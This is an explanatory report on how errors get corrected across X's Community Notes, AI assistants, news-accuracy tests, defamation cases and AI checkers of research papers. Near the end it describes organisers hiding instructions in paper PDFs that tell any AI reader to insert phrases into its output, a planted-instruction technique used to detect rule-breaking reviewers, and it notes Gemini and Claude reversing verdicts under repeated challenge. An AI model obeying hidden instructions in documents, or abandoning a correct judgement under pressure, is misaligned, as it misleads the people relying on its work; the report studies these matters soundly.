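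In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, which Grok writes and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Revision raised the notes' scores. Grok adopted 38 percent of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1 percent of those that made a value judgement. Only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached helpful status. They had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. X treats each revision as a new note, and only 41 percent of people who rated the first version also rated the second. Collaborative notes may still be worth having, because three-quarters of the posts they covered had no other note.

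Laprevotte proposes a rule that uses existing ratings to display more notes. X would also display a note if, on eight measures, its support was at least as strong and its opposition at least as weak as those of five notes it had displayed before. Tested on 857,256 past notes, the rule added 35,945 to those X had displayed, and it typically approved notes 0.9 hours sooner when both systems approved them. Randomly chosen raters whom X asked about notes gave favourable verdicts 86 percent of the time for the added notes, compared with 91 percent for X's own selection. In simulated attacks, one established account could suppress 5.6 percent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 percent, but five accounts together could get 17.7 percent of their targets displayed, up from 4.0 percent.

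### Whether human writers are leaving

Fewer people were writing notes even before AI writers had much influence. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that the number of monthly writers mostly declined during 2025. Of the writers who joined in early 2023, 63 percent were still writing notes six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who joined in late 2024. Requests, notes and ratings also fell in the three months after Grok's launch, perhaps because people could ask Grok about a post instead of waiting for a note, though the timing doesn't prove that Grok was the cause.

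Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had only AI notes proposed and 30 percent had only human ones, so AI and human writers often cover different posts. Displayed notes per day also rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

But judging by the same figures, X seems to display fewer human-written notes than before. For every 100 notes a day it displayed before the first AI writer arrived, all written by people, it displayed 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52 percent of them, as it had in June, people and other AI writers together wrote the remaining 89, so human-written notes fell by at least 11 percent. Some of that decline would probably have happened without AI writers.

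The loss of human writers could lead to further losses. Laprevotte cites research showing that people whose first note is displayed are far more likely to write again, but a newcomer now often finds that an AI writer has already written a note. X can replace a writer who leaves with another model, but contributors must rate notes before they can write any, so each one who quits also leaves fewer people to rate the models' notes.

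## AI assistants: errors made in private conversations

X shows an approved Community Note to everyone who sees the post. When someone puts a question to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, usually only that person sees the answer. If the answer is wrong, there is no published page for anyone else to correct.

### The same question from a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant when the Ostley Bridge opened. It gives the correct year, 1889, to 700 people and 1887 to the other 300, because models usually choose their words partly at random. None of the 300 can see that most people got a different date, and anyone who asks again will probably get 1889 and may assume that the error has gone. The title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the British fact-checking charity's chatbot benchmark, describes this problem.

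Most of the 300 will never find out that the year was wrong. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. If a quarter of the 300 open a source with the right year, and one in ten of those tells the company, as in Maier's newspaper surveys, the company will get seven or eight reports. On Wikipedia, one person who noticed could have fixed the page for everybody. Telling the assistant about the mistake does even less than reporting it to the company, because the model may use the corrected year for the rest of that conversation but can still give 1887 to the next person who asks.

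An AI company that stores conversations could search them for a known error, such as a wrong date, and notify the users who received it, much as a carmaker notifies owners of a defect. Newspapers lack this option because they can't tell who read a faulty story. AI companies don't appear to use it, and many users would object to a search of their private conversations.

### Where a company can make a repair

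Once a company's staff agree that the date is wrong, they can change the sources the assistant searches, the instructions it receives, the filters on its answers, or the model itself.

Many assistants search the web before answering. If 1887 came from a tourist website, correcting the website can also correct the assistant once the search engine has picked up the new version, which may take hours to weeks. The website's owner can do this without asking the AI company, which makes it the closest equivalent to editing Wikipedia. But it has no effect when the model answers from memory, and it may fail if the assistant finds the old date elsewhere, such as on Grokipedia.

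Developers also give the model written instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. A change to these instructions can reach every user within hours. This method works best for general faults, since a list of corrected facts would soon become too long to include. For example, a developer could tell the model to search the web before answering any question about a private individual. However, models don't always follow their instructions.

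A filter is a separate program that blocks certain questions or answers. Staff can add one quickly, but it can't replace a false statement with a true one, and it may block true statements too. For example, a filter on the name Bill Adair would block answers about both the journalist and the baseball manager whom Grokipedia merged.

The slowest repair is further training. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples, in this case with the right date. Training and testing may take days or months, and the correction can be narrow. A model that has learned to answer 1889 might still say that the bridge was 27 years old, rather than 25, when the First World War began. Developers can also remove the false date from the text they use to train the next model, but users have to wait for that model, and Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining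 would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

Quicker repairs, such as adding a search or a filter, do not change the model, so an error they hide may return when someone uses the model without them.

### How assistants answer questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC have run one of the largest tests of assistants' answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion BBC/EBU toolkit.

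The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 percent contained invented details or outdated information. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 81 percent had at least a minor problem.

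Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35 percent. Most of the difference came from sourcing, where Gemini had significant problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the others.

Poor sourcing makes errors harder to correct. If an assistant attributes a false claim to a newspaper that never made it, a reader can complain to the newspaper, but it has nothing to fix. Even correct answers can hide who is responsible. An EBU manager complains in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) that assistants make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences.

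The broadcasters aren't neutral, since they compete with assistants for audiences and are lobbying for regulation. Their 45 percent figure also counts bad attributions as well as false statements. The 20 percent of answers with accuracy problems is the better measure of error, and it is not obviously worse than the error rate of newspapers. In Maier's surveys, sources reported factual errors in 48 percent of American newspaper stories, although many of those errors were minor and a news story is usually longer than an assistant's answer.

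The assistants seem to have been improving. For questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the second. In October 2025 the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, and no repeat seems to have appeared since. The companies have replaced the models that were tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

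A smaller test in 2026 compared assistants with search engines, which many people would use instead. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot identified the false claim, and chatbots did better than search engines overall. The test covered only known propaganda, so it can't show how assistants handle questions about a local council meeting, but a search engine that returns pages matching a false question doesn't correct the error.

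### How often models guess

An assistant that admits it doesn't know leaves nothing to correct. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess instead. Its test asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions the model declined).

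The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 20 has a rate of 50 percent, although only 20 percent of its replies are wrong.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported guessing rates of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models guessed far less. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

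The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Together with the other figures, this gives an approximate breakdown for four of the models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
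| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The last column is probably the most useful to someone deciding whether to check a definite answer. By that measure, Argon is the most reliable of the four, though it gives a full answer to only half the questions.

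These figures are much higher than users should expect in everyday use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that the questions are chosen to be hard for leading models, which have to answer without tools such as web search. The differences between models still suggest that developers can prevent many errors at once by teaching a model to decline to answer, without finding and correcting each error. The model would then answer fewer questions, and a company whose customers prefer a confident guess may not want that.

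### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, according to the complaint that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed on his behalf. But the answer correctly stated his home town and that he has three sons, and a neighbour who recognised those details might have been more inclined to believe the rest.

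Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply, but ChatGPT stopped repeating the false story after an update. In *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that noyb credits web search, which ChatGPT had begun using when people asked who someone was. OpenAI made that change before noyb filed its complaint. Holmen and noyb still worried that the model retained the false information, and the original conversation remained online.

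On 20 March 2025, noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. It also suggested that the authority impose a fine.

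It is unclear how well those orders would work. Deleting the output would remove one copy of the story. The training text may never have contained a false statement about Holmen, since a model can invent a life story about someone it has almost no information on. Fine-tuning might stop the model from calling him a murderer, but the model could still invent other claims about him. An order to make the model decline questions about people it has little information on would address the cause more directly.

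noyb had argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's small Irish office had no real control over ChatGPT. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became the lead authority all the same. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending, and the latest update in its log was from 30 June 2025. Other European regulators had started out quickly. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and Cross-Border Data Forum recalls that their momentum then seemed unstoppable.

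Regulators can settle a complaint sooner when the company can do what the person wants. In August 2026 the DPC (2026) published a decision on a complaint from someone who had asked an AI company for a copy of their data and objected to its use in training. The company provided the data and promised to filter the person's verified personal data out of future training runs. The complainant raised no further objection, so the DPC treated the matter as resolved. This protects the person's privacy, but a similar promise would have done little for Holmen, because a model with even less information about him would have had more gaps to fill.

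### Suing over a false answer

People can also sue for defamation, but they normally have to show that someone else saw the false statement. A person defamed in an assistant's answers may never learn what other people have seen.

It is easier to find witnesses to errors in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, than to errors in private conversations. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes a case in which the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own words, which made the company liable for them. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the decision could apply to every AI answer engine if it is upheld. The decision may be overturned, because Google plans to appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling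 That Makes It Legally Liable*, Tech Times, 2026).

In the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over allegedly defamatory statements by its AI tools. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the case. The ruling lets the suit continue but does not settle whether Google is liable.

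American public figures who sue for defamation have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is difficult when no employee wrote or read the statement. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual attempt to prove it by using the chatbot's own output as evidence against Google. But if the model invents facts about Starbuck, it may also invent facts about Google. A dated complaint that Google received and ignored would be much better evidence of what the company knew.

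Neither area of law would help correct the Ostley Bridge's opening date, because the date is not information about a person and getting it wrong defames nobody.

### A standard way to report flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system for AI based on software security, where outside researchers have established ways to tell companies about weaknesses in their programs. A researcher would fill in a standard flaw report giving the system and version, the problem, how to reproduce it and how serious it is. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. A shared coordination centre would send each report to every developer and organisation the flaw might affect.

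The shared channel suits AI particularly well because models from different developers make many of the same errors, and a report to one developer would help only that developer's users.

Users of most assistants can currently press a thumbs-down button or fill in a feedback form, but they rarely learn what the company did about it and can't see whether other people have reported the same error. On Grokipedia, by contrast, contributors can at least read the decision and the reason for it. Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, but these usually cover security weaknesses, not ordinary false answers.

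Longpre and colleagues focus mainly on flaws that researchers find, such as ways around a model's safeguards. Such a detailed form would be poorly suited to reporting a single wrong date, but would work better for patterns of error. For example, the EBU's journalists could have submitted one report on Gemini's sourcing problems and how often they occurred, instead of hundreds of complaints about separate answers.

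Grouping complaints in this way would also help with volume. Suppose an assistant gives 100 million answers a day and users report one in 10,000. At ten minutes per report, the company would need more than 200 full-time staff just to read them. Software could group similar reports, but a complaint about a rare error affecting one person, such as Holmen's, could then easily be missed among thousands about a popular topic.

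Many reports would also be wrong. A politician's supporters might report every unflattering answer, much as the Telegram subscribers rated down an accurate Community Note, and a model can write a convincing complaint in seconds. The company could require evidence, such as a link to a reliable source, and give less weight to reports from people whose earlier ones were unfounded. Strict requirements would discourage campaigns, but they would also make it harder to report an error for someone like Holmen, who can't link to a source proving that a murder never happened.

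Staff can't always reproduce an error. If an assistant gives a false answer 5 percent of the time, an employee who asks the question ten times has a 60 percent chance of never seeing it. The employee would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The company can confirm the error without repeating the question if the user agrees to attach the original conversation, along with the model version, the instructions and any web pages the assistant used.

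Staff have to repeat the question many times to find out whether a repair has worked. An assistant that still makes the mistake 5 percent of the time would give ten correct answers in a row about 60 percent of the time.

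## AI systems that check research papers

An AI assistant's mistakes are hard to correct partly because few people can notice them. Research papers have a similar problem, since referees miss most errors in a manuscript and few readers check the details after publication. Companies and research groups now use language models to look for these errors, and several teams have tested how many the models find.

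### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models looked for errors planted in ten open-access psychology papers. With help from Claude, Litvak listed 62 kinds of error, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims, and planted ten errors in each paper. The first set was far too easy for the models, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis needed and, in another paper, the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

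Litvak then gave the papers to models from three companies and to two commercial reviewing tools, Refine and Reviewer3. Another model compared their comments with the list of planted errors. Litvak ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 with two settings each, and the table shows the better result for each.

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
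| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Even the worst system found about the same share of errors as the BMJ's referees, though the papers and errors were different. The systems also wrote very long reviews. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, which would take an author more than eight hours to work through at ten minutes each. Roughly seven of those comments matched planted errors. Litvak didn't check the other 44, so it's unknown how many were false alarms and how many identified real faults in the original papers.

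Combining different systems uncovered additional errors, bringing the total to 93 of the 100, but running the same model three times did not. Refine added more to the best model's results than any other system did, which may justify its price for some journals. According to Litvak, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced that they will add Refine's assessments to their submission process.

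### Seven errors that every system missed

If the nine systems had made their mistakes independently, the share of errors that escaped all of them would have been

0.29 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.001.

That is about 0.1 errors in 100. Seven escaped, or roughly 70 times as many, so the systems share blind spots.

All seven were omissions. Litvak had edited one paper to remove the details of pre-registration (a public record of a study's plan, made before the study begins) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. None of the systems flagged the omission.

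Omissions are hard to notice because the remaining text can be consistent. Suppose the study of rust in the Ostley Bridge doesn't mention how the engineer chose which girders to measure. No sentence in it is wrong, so a checker has to know that such a paper should explain this choice and notice that this one doesn't. Litvak cites earlier research in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had the original document.

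Some of the seven may not have been real errors. Litvak checked only a sample of the planted errors by hand, and if another passage supplied the deleted information, the systems were right not to comment. Even if five were not real errors, the remaining two would be about 20 times the expected number.

Results are similar outside psychology. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject classes, including econometrics, genomics and high-energy physics. Their main results come from 24 papers. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, found 71.6 percent of the errors, almost the same as the best result in Litvak's test. OpenAIReview is a program that goes through a paper one passage at a time while keeping a summary of the paper's definitions and claims.

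Five other models running inside the same program each found between 33.0 and 68.1 percent of the errors. Together, the six models missed 16.7 percent of the errors, compared with the 0.7 percent they would have missed if they had been independent.

The planted errors, which a model had written, may partly explain this gap. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of them by hand and judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. These doubtful cases make up 17.5 percent of the sample, close to the share of planted errors that all six models missed. The doubtful errors and the missed ones may not be the same, but the models together may have found a larger share of the genuine errors than their combined total of 83.3 percent.

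GPT-5.5 did worst on small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a changed subscript, finding 47 percent of them. It found 85 percent of the flaws in how researchers designed or interpreted experiments. These flaws may be easier to find because a bad interpretation conflicts with much of the surrounding text, while a flipped sign may affect only one equation.

Several models can also raise the same false alarm. When all nine models in Kohli's panel got an item wrong, about half of their wrong answers reported a contradiction that most people hadn't seen. An editor who accepts a flag because several models agree on it may therefore be accepting a shared mistake. It also isn't always clear which models will agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, in one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87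 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has described any direct connection between them.

### Systems that check in different ways

Some pairs of AI checkers make nearly independent mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers and compared 12 systems. Their own system, Skepthical, must fetch and read cited papers, run code to check numbers and use an algebra program to check equations. They gave another, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, the same instructions and the means to do all of this.

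Claude Code, which never fetched a cited paper, found 27 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical found 47 percent. Their results on these errors were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04), so together they would find about 60 percent. The correlation was equally low for numerical errors, and together they would find about 98 percent of those. Both systems used Claude models, though Skepthical also used models from Google and OpenAI. How each system checked a paper seems to have mattered more than which company's model it used.

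In machine learning, however, reading the cited papers gave Skepthical no advantage. It found 53 percent of the citation errors, while two models without tools found 58 percent. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that models know the machine learning literature well enough to recognise many bad citations from memory. Memory would be less useful for checking papers on obscure subjects.

A system may not use the tools it is given. When the researchers gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it ran no code and found 29 percent of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 longer programs and found 61 percent.

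The same experiment measured false alarms, which Litvak's didn't. The researchers ran every system on unaltered copies of the papers, and an AI panel judged the flags using code and an algebra program. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of flags were clearly false. But among flags about mathematics, 30 percent were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. These figures may be too low overall, because the panel ignored tentative comments and counted ambiguous flags separately. No person checked the panel's verdicts on false alarms.

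Instructions also affected the balance between missed errors and false alarms. With a short list of things to look for, GPT-5.5 found 69 percent of the astrophysics errors, and 17 percent of its flags on the unaltered papers were false. With much longer instructions, it found 61 percent, but only 3 percent of its flags were false. An author checking a draft might prefer the short list, while someone planning to report errors in other people's papers should use the longer instructions.

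Authors seem to mind false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where it made 27,587 comments on 1,100 papers. Users voted on only 2.5 percent of the comments, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. Of the votes against, 39 percent went to comments that flagged something that wasn't a problem, and 17 percent went to comments on trivial points.

### Errors in published papers

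Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones researchers make. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2025 test on real errors serious enough for a published correction. No model found more than 21.1 percent of them, and at most 6.1 percent of any model's flags were right. The models are old, and if the researchers counted a flag as right only when it matched a known correction, they would have counted some real errors as false alarms. The result is still a reason not to expect a 71 percent detection rate on ordinary papers.

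*To Err Is Human*, which counted mistakes in published AI papers, provides more encouraging evidence. Its checker uses GPT-5 twice, first to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and then to re-examine each one to remove false alarms. The second pass is unlikely to be an independent check because it uses the same model.

The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of the papers. The researchers reviewed the flags on a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 83 percent of them. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of those errors. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the average paper contains about 6.4 real mistakes (4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60).

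Both rates are uncertain. All 60 papers had at least one flag that the checker had marked as potentially serious, so its accuracy may differ on other papers. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker.

They thought that 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes could change a result or mislead readers. Referees had accepted a 2021 paper with a theorem that a certain kind of neural network always gives different outputs for different graphs. The checker flagged a step in the proof, and a researcher then disproved the theorem by constructing two different graphs with the same output. In another paper that referees had accepted, one mistake invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

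Many of the false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. Another false alarm involved a paper that used the letter Z for something other papers usually call by a different letter, although the paper defined it clearly.

The checker also suggested fixes, which most of the other systems don't attempt. It proposed 207 fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes, and people judged 157 of the fixes correct. That is 75.8 percent of the proposed fixes and 65 percent of the confirmed mistakes, but the paper's abstract incorrectly describes the 75.8 percent as a share of the identified mistakes.

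With only the manuscript, neither an AI checker nor a human referee can notice the mistyped gauge reading from the Ostley Bridge. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a study in which a model was far better at finding known problems in AI-run research projects when it had the code and logs as well as the paper. Asking authors for their data may therefore help more than adding another model to read the same manuscript.

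### An error in economic theory that stood for 40 years

A flawed argument can be harder to find than a wrong number. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) tested AI models on four published papers whose errors Toda had helped to find or correct. The most important was a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, which has more than 2,000 citations. One of its proofs relies on the interest rate settling at a particular value, but the paper's assumptions guarantee this only if the economy starts close enough to that value. Pham and Toda published a correction in May 2026.

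Toda uploaded Tirole's paper to Gemini, Refine, Claude and ChatGPT Pro. None of them identified the error at first. ChatGPT Pro came closest, replying that the result was correct but the proof was not fully rigorous. When Toda asked why one step followed, it replied that the step was unjustified, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. A draft of the correction had been online since July 2025, but ChatGPT Pro probably didn't copy it, because Toda had turned off web search and the counterexample was different from the published one.

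ChatGPT Pro did better on the other papers. For two of them, it found the flaw in the proof as soon as Toda asked it to check the relevant proposition. This seems to conflict with Toda's summary that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. But corrections to both papers had been public for years and may have been in the model's training data.

The experiment included no correct proofs for comparison. Gemini and Claude changed their verdicts after Toda challenged them repeatedly, but repeated challenges from an expert might also lead a model to reject a correct proof. ChatGPT Pro's counterexample is better evidence, because anyone can check whether it satisfies the assumptions and contradicts the conclusion. Claude also offered a counterexample, but it violated one of Tirole's assumptions.

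Toda concludes that AI can't yet refute economic theory on its own, but that a competent person using a leading model would probably do better than a typical referee. The comparison with referees may reflect careless refereeing as much as AI's ability. Ten referees and advisers had evaluated one of the four papers for journals, and Toda saw no sign that any of them had read the proof. The conclusion about AI working alone may already be out of date, because AI companies have released stronger models since Toda ran the tests in May 2026.

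### Two trials in live peer review

At the ICLR 2025 conference, an AI system read reviewers' reports and suggested improvements to them. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive this feedback. The system looked for vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the paper had already answered. For example, when one reviewer asked how a method performed on the model Llama, it pointed to a table with those results. Only the reviewers and the conference's chairs saw the suggestions, and reviewers could ignore them.

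Reviewers revised 27 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9 percent of reviews in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews, researchers preferred the revised version 89 times, but the sample included only reviews whose authors had adopted most of the suggestions. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for comments and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

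In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received such feedback. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of a paper.

The ICML 2026 trial tested a rule about reviewers' use of AI rather than an AI tool. Kim and colleagues describe two policies, one banning AI in reviewing and the other allowing reviewers to use it to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to ask for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the one banning AI.

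The policy made almost no difference to decisions. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer. The area chairs who supervised the reviewing rated them slightly higher, apparently partly because of their length.

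Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of those under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy reported a use it didn't allow. The organisers had hidden instructions in the PDFs for any AI system to include two phrases in its output. The phrases turned up in about 1.5 percent of reviews under the ban. If the survey is representative, the hidden instructions detected only about one violation in 15. The violations also made the two groups more alike, so the trial is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone complied.

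Neither trial measured how many errors reviewers caught. Nobody had a list of the errors in the submissions, and neither intervention was designed to find them. The ICLR system commented on reviews and was built not to suggest new criticisms, while ICML prohibited the uses of AI most likely to expose a flaw. Decisions and scores are poor substitutes for that count, because AI might reveal errors in some papers and clear up misunderstandings about others, leaving the average score unchanged.

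A trial could test whether AI checkers help reviewers find errors. If some authors agreed, the organisers would plant a known error in a copy of their paper and give half of the reviewers an AI checker's report. They would count how many reviewers in each group mentioned the error, then have the original paper reviewed normally. This would take extra reviewing time, but much less than introducing AI checkers everywhere and learning later that they don't help.

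Such a trial should also measure whether different reviewers still find different errors. If three referees run a paper through similar models, an editor may receive three reports that miss the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula that Kohli used, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. Reviewing differs from forecasting, but referees who relied on the same few models would probably become less independent than they are now.

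### Auditing the whole literature

The checker in *To Err Is Human* costs less than 50 cents per paper, so checking a million papers would cost under $500,000. Kaurov and Oreskes, in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect someone to try to audit the entire scientific record. They argue that the audit would find some fraud and many more ordinary errors, and that scientists should prepare for it or run it themselves.

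Following up the results would take far more work than producing them. At 4.66 flags per paper, an audit of a million papers would produce 4.66 million flags, of which about 780,000 would be false if the checker were as accurate as in the test. Spending ten minutes on each flag would take about 430 people a full year. Journals would then have to decide what to correct, and they are already slow to act on complaints from human readers.

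Authors would have to do much of the work. Some would have to defend a correct paper they wrote 20 years ago, perhaps without the original data, while others have left research or died. A public list of flagged papers could damage a scientist's reputation long before anyone found out that a missing square root sign had caused the flag.

One audit has already made false accusations on a large scale. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models were "phantoms" that matched no publication, and attributed most of them to AI. İlter re-examined the data after a reader asked how the 17.0 percent fitted with other figures in the paper, and corrected the study that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026).

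The audit program had damaged many of the citations it read from PDFs. For example, it often added extra text to the end of a paper's identifier and then reported that the identifier did not exist. İlter repeated the audit using the authors' source files, checked the doubtful references individually, and found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14 percent) were fabricated. None of the 939 original "phantoms" was among the 13.

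The first audit could not have found most of the 13 fabricated references, because it extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, including three that contained nine of the fabrications. Most of the fabricated references used parts of real ones, such as a genuine subject with invented authors, and two carried the correct identifier of a real paper. An automatic comparison of authors' names flagged only two of the nine references of this kind, and İlter had to read the entries to find the rest.

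Kaurov and Oreskes worry most about how the public would interpret an audit. People may see exposed errors as proof that science is broken rather than as science correcting itself, and a company or an anti-science group could run an audit to encourage that view. Kaurov and Oreskes think an AI auditor's apparent impartiality would make the results more persuasive. A news outlet could run the headline that 99 percent of AI papers contain mistakes, which would be close to the checker's results but would omit that most of the mistakes were minor.

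Kaurov and Oreskes propose that scientists give the public a more modest picture of research, in which most papers make small contributions and some contain errors. That might soften the reaction to an accurate audit, but it wouldn't help authors whom an inaccurate audit had accused. Kaurov and Oreskes say little about such false alarms. İlter's first result stood for about ten months, and it might have stood much longer if the reader hadn't asked about the numbers.

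An auditor could reduce the harm by having a person confirm each serious flag, giving the authors time to reply, and publishing the evidence with the accusation. These steps would make auditing every paper unaffordable, so the audit would have to begin with papers that many others rely on, such as trials cited in medical guidelines.

For new papers, the best time to run a checker is before submission. The engineer who wrote the study of the Ostley Bridge still has the gauge readings and can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes without anyone else hearing of it. If the flag is right, the engineer can fix the number before other papers repeat it.

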